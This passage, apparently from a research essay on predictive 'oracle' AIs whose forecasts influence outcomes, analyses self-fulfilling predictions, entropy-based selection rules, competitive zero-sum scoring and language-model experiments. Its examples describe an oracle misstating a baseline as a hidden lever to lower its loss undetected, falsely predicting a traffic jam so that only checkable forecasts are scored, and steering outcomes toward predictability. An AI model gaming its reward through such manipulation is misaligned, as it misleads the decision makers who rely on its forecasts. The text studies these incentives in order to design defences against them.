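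The effect also depends on which variables the entropy covers. Suppose a rival company has an even chance of surviving if the oracle tells the founder 0.1. If the oracle announces 0.8 or 0.9, the founder's company attracts most of the available money and the rival's chance falls to 5 or 2 percent, respectively. Assume that the two companies' outcomes are independent given the announcement. Their joint entropy is then 1.018 after an announcement of 0.1, 0.699 after 0.8 and 0.423 after 0.9, so a rule that covered both companies would choose 0.1 instead of 0.8. A rule that covers only the question asked gives no assurance about the wider world, because it can make the rest of the market more certain while making one company's future less so.

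Expanding the list to cover every variable would be impractical, and designers would have to decide how finely to describe each one. They could instead apply the rule only to the forecast variable, because that is where an accuracy reward creates the incentive. This would be a reasonable way to counter one known bias, but it wouldn't make the oracle's influence small.

A predictor may also know that its forecasts depend on one another, which creates a less obvious problem. Suppose the founder's investors know that the oracle will give another forecast next year. If they expect that forecast to be slightly gloomy, every value of this year's reaction function might be half a percentage point lower. Only the fixed point near 0.1 would then remain, so maximum entropy selection would have to choose it.

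The oracle could therefore follow the rule this year and still determine the founder's prospects through what people expect it to say next year. If it favored failure, it could make a habit of predicting failure, and each prediction would be the only correct one when it was made. Maximum entropy limits a predictor's choice only after everything else is taken as given, including the predictor's own later behavior.

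Designers could apply the rule to a whole series of forecasts at once, or ask what the system would predict if its answers had no influence. A whole series would be much harder to analyse, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The counterfactual question avoids this loop but has the drawbacks described earlier. For example, several predictors can still lead one another to a self-fulfilling result. An oracle that faces such loops needs some further limit on its behavior, because high entropy at each step is not enough.

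### Staying close to a baseline

Minimum cross-entropy selection handles the border dispute much better than maximum entropy does. If the chance of war without a forecast is 0.03, the rule selects 0.02, so the forecast changes the chance of war very little. Rare disasters stay rare under this rule as long as there is a fixed point near their probability without a forecast.

The rule keeps the outcome close to the baseline even when the baseline is bad. In the bank-run example, suppose the chance of a run would be 0.85 if the newspaper printed nothing. Under the rule, the newspaper would print 0.9, although a forecast of 0.1 would also be correct and would probably save the bank. An oracle that follows the rule therefore does little to cause or prevent disasters. Some designers may accept this in order to limit the system's influence, particularly if they don't trust its values.

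The baseline estimate needs to be protected from the accuracy reward, which can encourage the oracle to use the estimate as a hidden lever over which forecast is selected. Suppose the founder's true baseline is 0.45, so that the rule selects 0.8. If the oracle supplies its own estimate and says 0.43, the rule selects 0.1 instead, and the oracle's expected log loss falls from 0.500 to 0.325. Checking the founder's results would not expose the misstatement, because the announced forecast would be correct.

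Developers could use a separate system for the baseline and reward it only on answers that nobody reads, as in the training method for counterfactual questions. They could train another system to estimate the reaction function. Neither system would gain by favoring a particular fixed point if its own reward didn't depend on the final announcement. Public code could combine the two estimates, as in the proposal for explicit, audited criteria. This arrangement is safer than trusting one oracle to apply the rule to itself. But expected later forecasts can change the reaction function under this rule too, and may also change the baseline.

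### Making predictors compete

Another way to remove the incentive is to ask what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. Boeken and colleagues show that if a forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome, each conditional question has a single correct answer. The founder's investors could ask for her chance of success if they invested 1 million, 18 million or 26 million dollars. They would then choose how much to invest instead of choosing among fixed points. An optimistic forecast might also make her employees work harder, so the questions would have to specify their effort too.

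Ordinary scores still reward manipulation here. If traffic on one road is hard to predict, a forecaster can falsely predict a jam there and send everyone to a second road where traffic is predictable. Its forecast for the second road will be accurate, and nobody will test its forecast for the first. Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility theorem for classical scores in this setting. One remedy rewards the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, with a smaller reward for accuracy, but someone then has to specify what counts as a good outcome.

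In a medical example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. No single forecast is correct, so neither entropy rule has a forecast to select. Repeated retraining would move the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, and at that forecast the patients don't get the extra care. Conditional forecasts don't solve this by themselves. Death is easier to predict at 90 percent risk than at 20 percent, so the oracle scores best by predicting that extra care would raise the risk of death.

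Hudson's solution is to make two or more predictors compete for accuracy. With two predictors, if the unit takes action a and the resulting distribution is q, the first predictor's reward is

S(p₁, q) − S(p₂, q),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for that action. The second predictor's reward has the opposite sign. An action with a more predictable result improves both scores equally, so the advantage cancels. Conditional on any action, each predictor still does best by being honest about it.

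The unit also needs a way to decide when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favorable forecast for each action. Suppose one predictor falsely forecasts that extra care would raise the risk to 95 percent, while the other gives the true 20 percent. The unit provides the care, and under the logarithmic score the first predictor's expected score is about 1.9 lower than the second's. If the first predictor instead falsely forecasts that the risk without care is only 10 percent, the unit withholds care and that predictor's expected score is about 1.8 lower. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth.

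The guarantee of honesty covers only forecasts for the chosen action. Forecasts for other actions can be somewhat wrong, because nobody tests them. A decision rule that chooses an action on which the predictors disagree, whenever there is one, would make honesty strictly best for every action. But then even a little noise in the forecasts could lead to a terrible choice. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can provide the guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentive by accident.

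Competition works for a single published number too. Let one oracle publish p, and let a second see p and then privately forecast the result. The second does best with f(p), so the first expects

S(p, f(p)) − G(f(p)).

This is 0 at every fixed point and negative everywhere else. The second oracle's score replaces the entropy estimate that Boeken and colleagues obtain from repeated outcomes, so the method can also be used for a one-off election. In the election, announcing 0.8 would give the first oracle an expected score of −0.014 under squared error, and announcing 0.6 would give it 0. For the founder, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would again tie. Competition removes the incentive to prefer predictable outcomes, but an entropy rule could still be used to choose among the fixed points.

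All this requires the predictors to have the same information. If the second oracle had no information and always reported one half, its logarithmic score would be a constant −0.693. Subtracting a constant doesn't change incentives, so the founder's oracle would go back to reporting 0.975. Hudson's theorems assume that every predictor has access to the true probabilities, and what happens when their information differs is an open problem.

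Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker read the forecasts and tended to take the actions that seemed best. Hudson deliberately let the predictor learn during training from its influence on those decisions.

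With ordinary training, the predictor became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Hudson then tried two forms of competition, one against an identical copy and one between two slightly different forecasts from the same network. In both, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

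A second experiment began with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced this behavior further and faster than training without any reward for influence. Competition against an identical copy had about the same effect as removing the reward, and the difference between the two forms of competition was not statistically significant. The results held when Hudson changed the score, the number of predictors and the way the decision maker combined their forecasts. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when the competitors share one network, and therefore nearly all their information, but weaker evidence about rival systems from different companies.

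For yes-or-no questions with several correct answers, joint scoring is a better remedy for the accuracy incentive than maximum entropy selection, because it addresses the reward directly and doesn't push events towards even odds. An entropy rule is useful afterwards if the designers need one number and have no better basis for choosing one.

### Evidence from current language models

Developers first train large language models to predict existing text, which gives the models no direct reward for making the world predictable. Later training may give them one, especially if it rewards a model for the results of its answers. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether deployed models favor self-fulfilling forecasts. Recent experiments have tested closely related questions, but not quite this one.

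In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro progressively more information about the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that prices and forecasts shape the economic facts they are supposed to reflect. The models then forecast markets during past booms and busts, including the dot-com bubble of 1996 to 2001. This design tests whether knowing about feedback makes a model a better forecaster, but it can't test whether a model would use its own influence, because its forecasts can't change past prices.

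Two other studies let the forecasts affect prices. *Machine Spirits* (2026) places language models in a version of the asset market that Hommes and colleagues used with people. Pay falls with the square of the forecast error and reaches zero at an error of 7. If the price equation is the typical one described earlier, six models that all forecast 80 would earn about 98 percent of the maximum, even though the only fixed point is 60. A bubble would not show that a model had deliberately caused it, because the models might be extrapolating, as people do.

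*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) compares a market of this kind with one in which higher forecasts lower the price. The comparison can show whether models respond to the direction of feedback, which matters for any forecast that people act on. But neither market has more than one exactly correct forecast, so the comparison can't show whether a model tends to choose the more predictable ones when there are several.

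These designs give no reason to think that current models choose among self-fulfilling forecasts to improve their scores, but they don't rule it out. To test this directly, experimenters could give a model the founder's reaction function, ask it for one number, and draw the outcome with the probability that its answer produces. They could train some copies with the ordinary logarithmic score and others with joint scoring. If the theory carries over to language models, training that rewards the effects of an announcement should move the first group towards 0.975, while the second group should settle on 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9.
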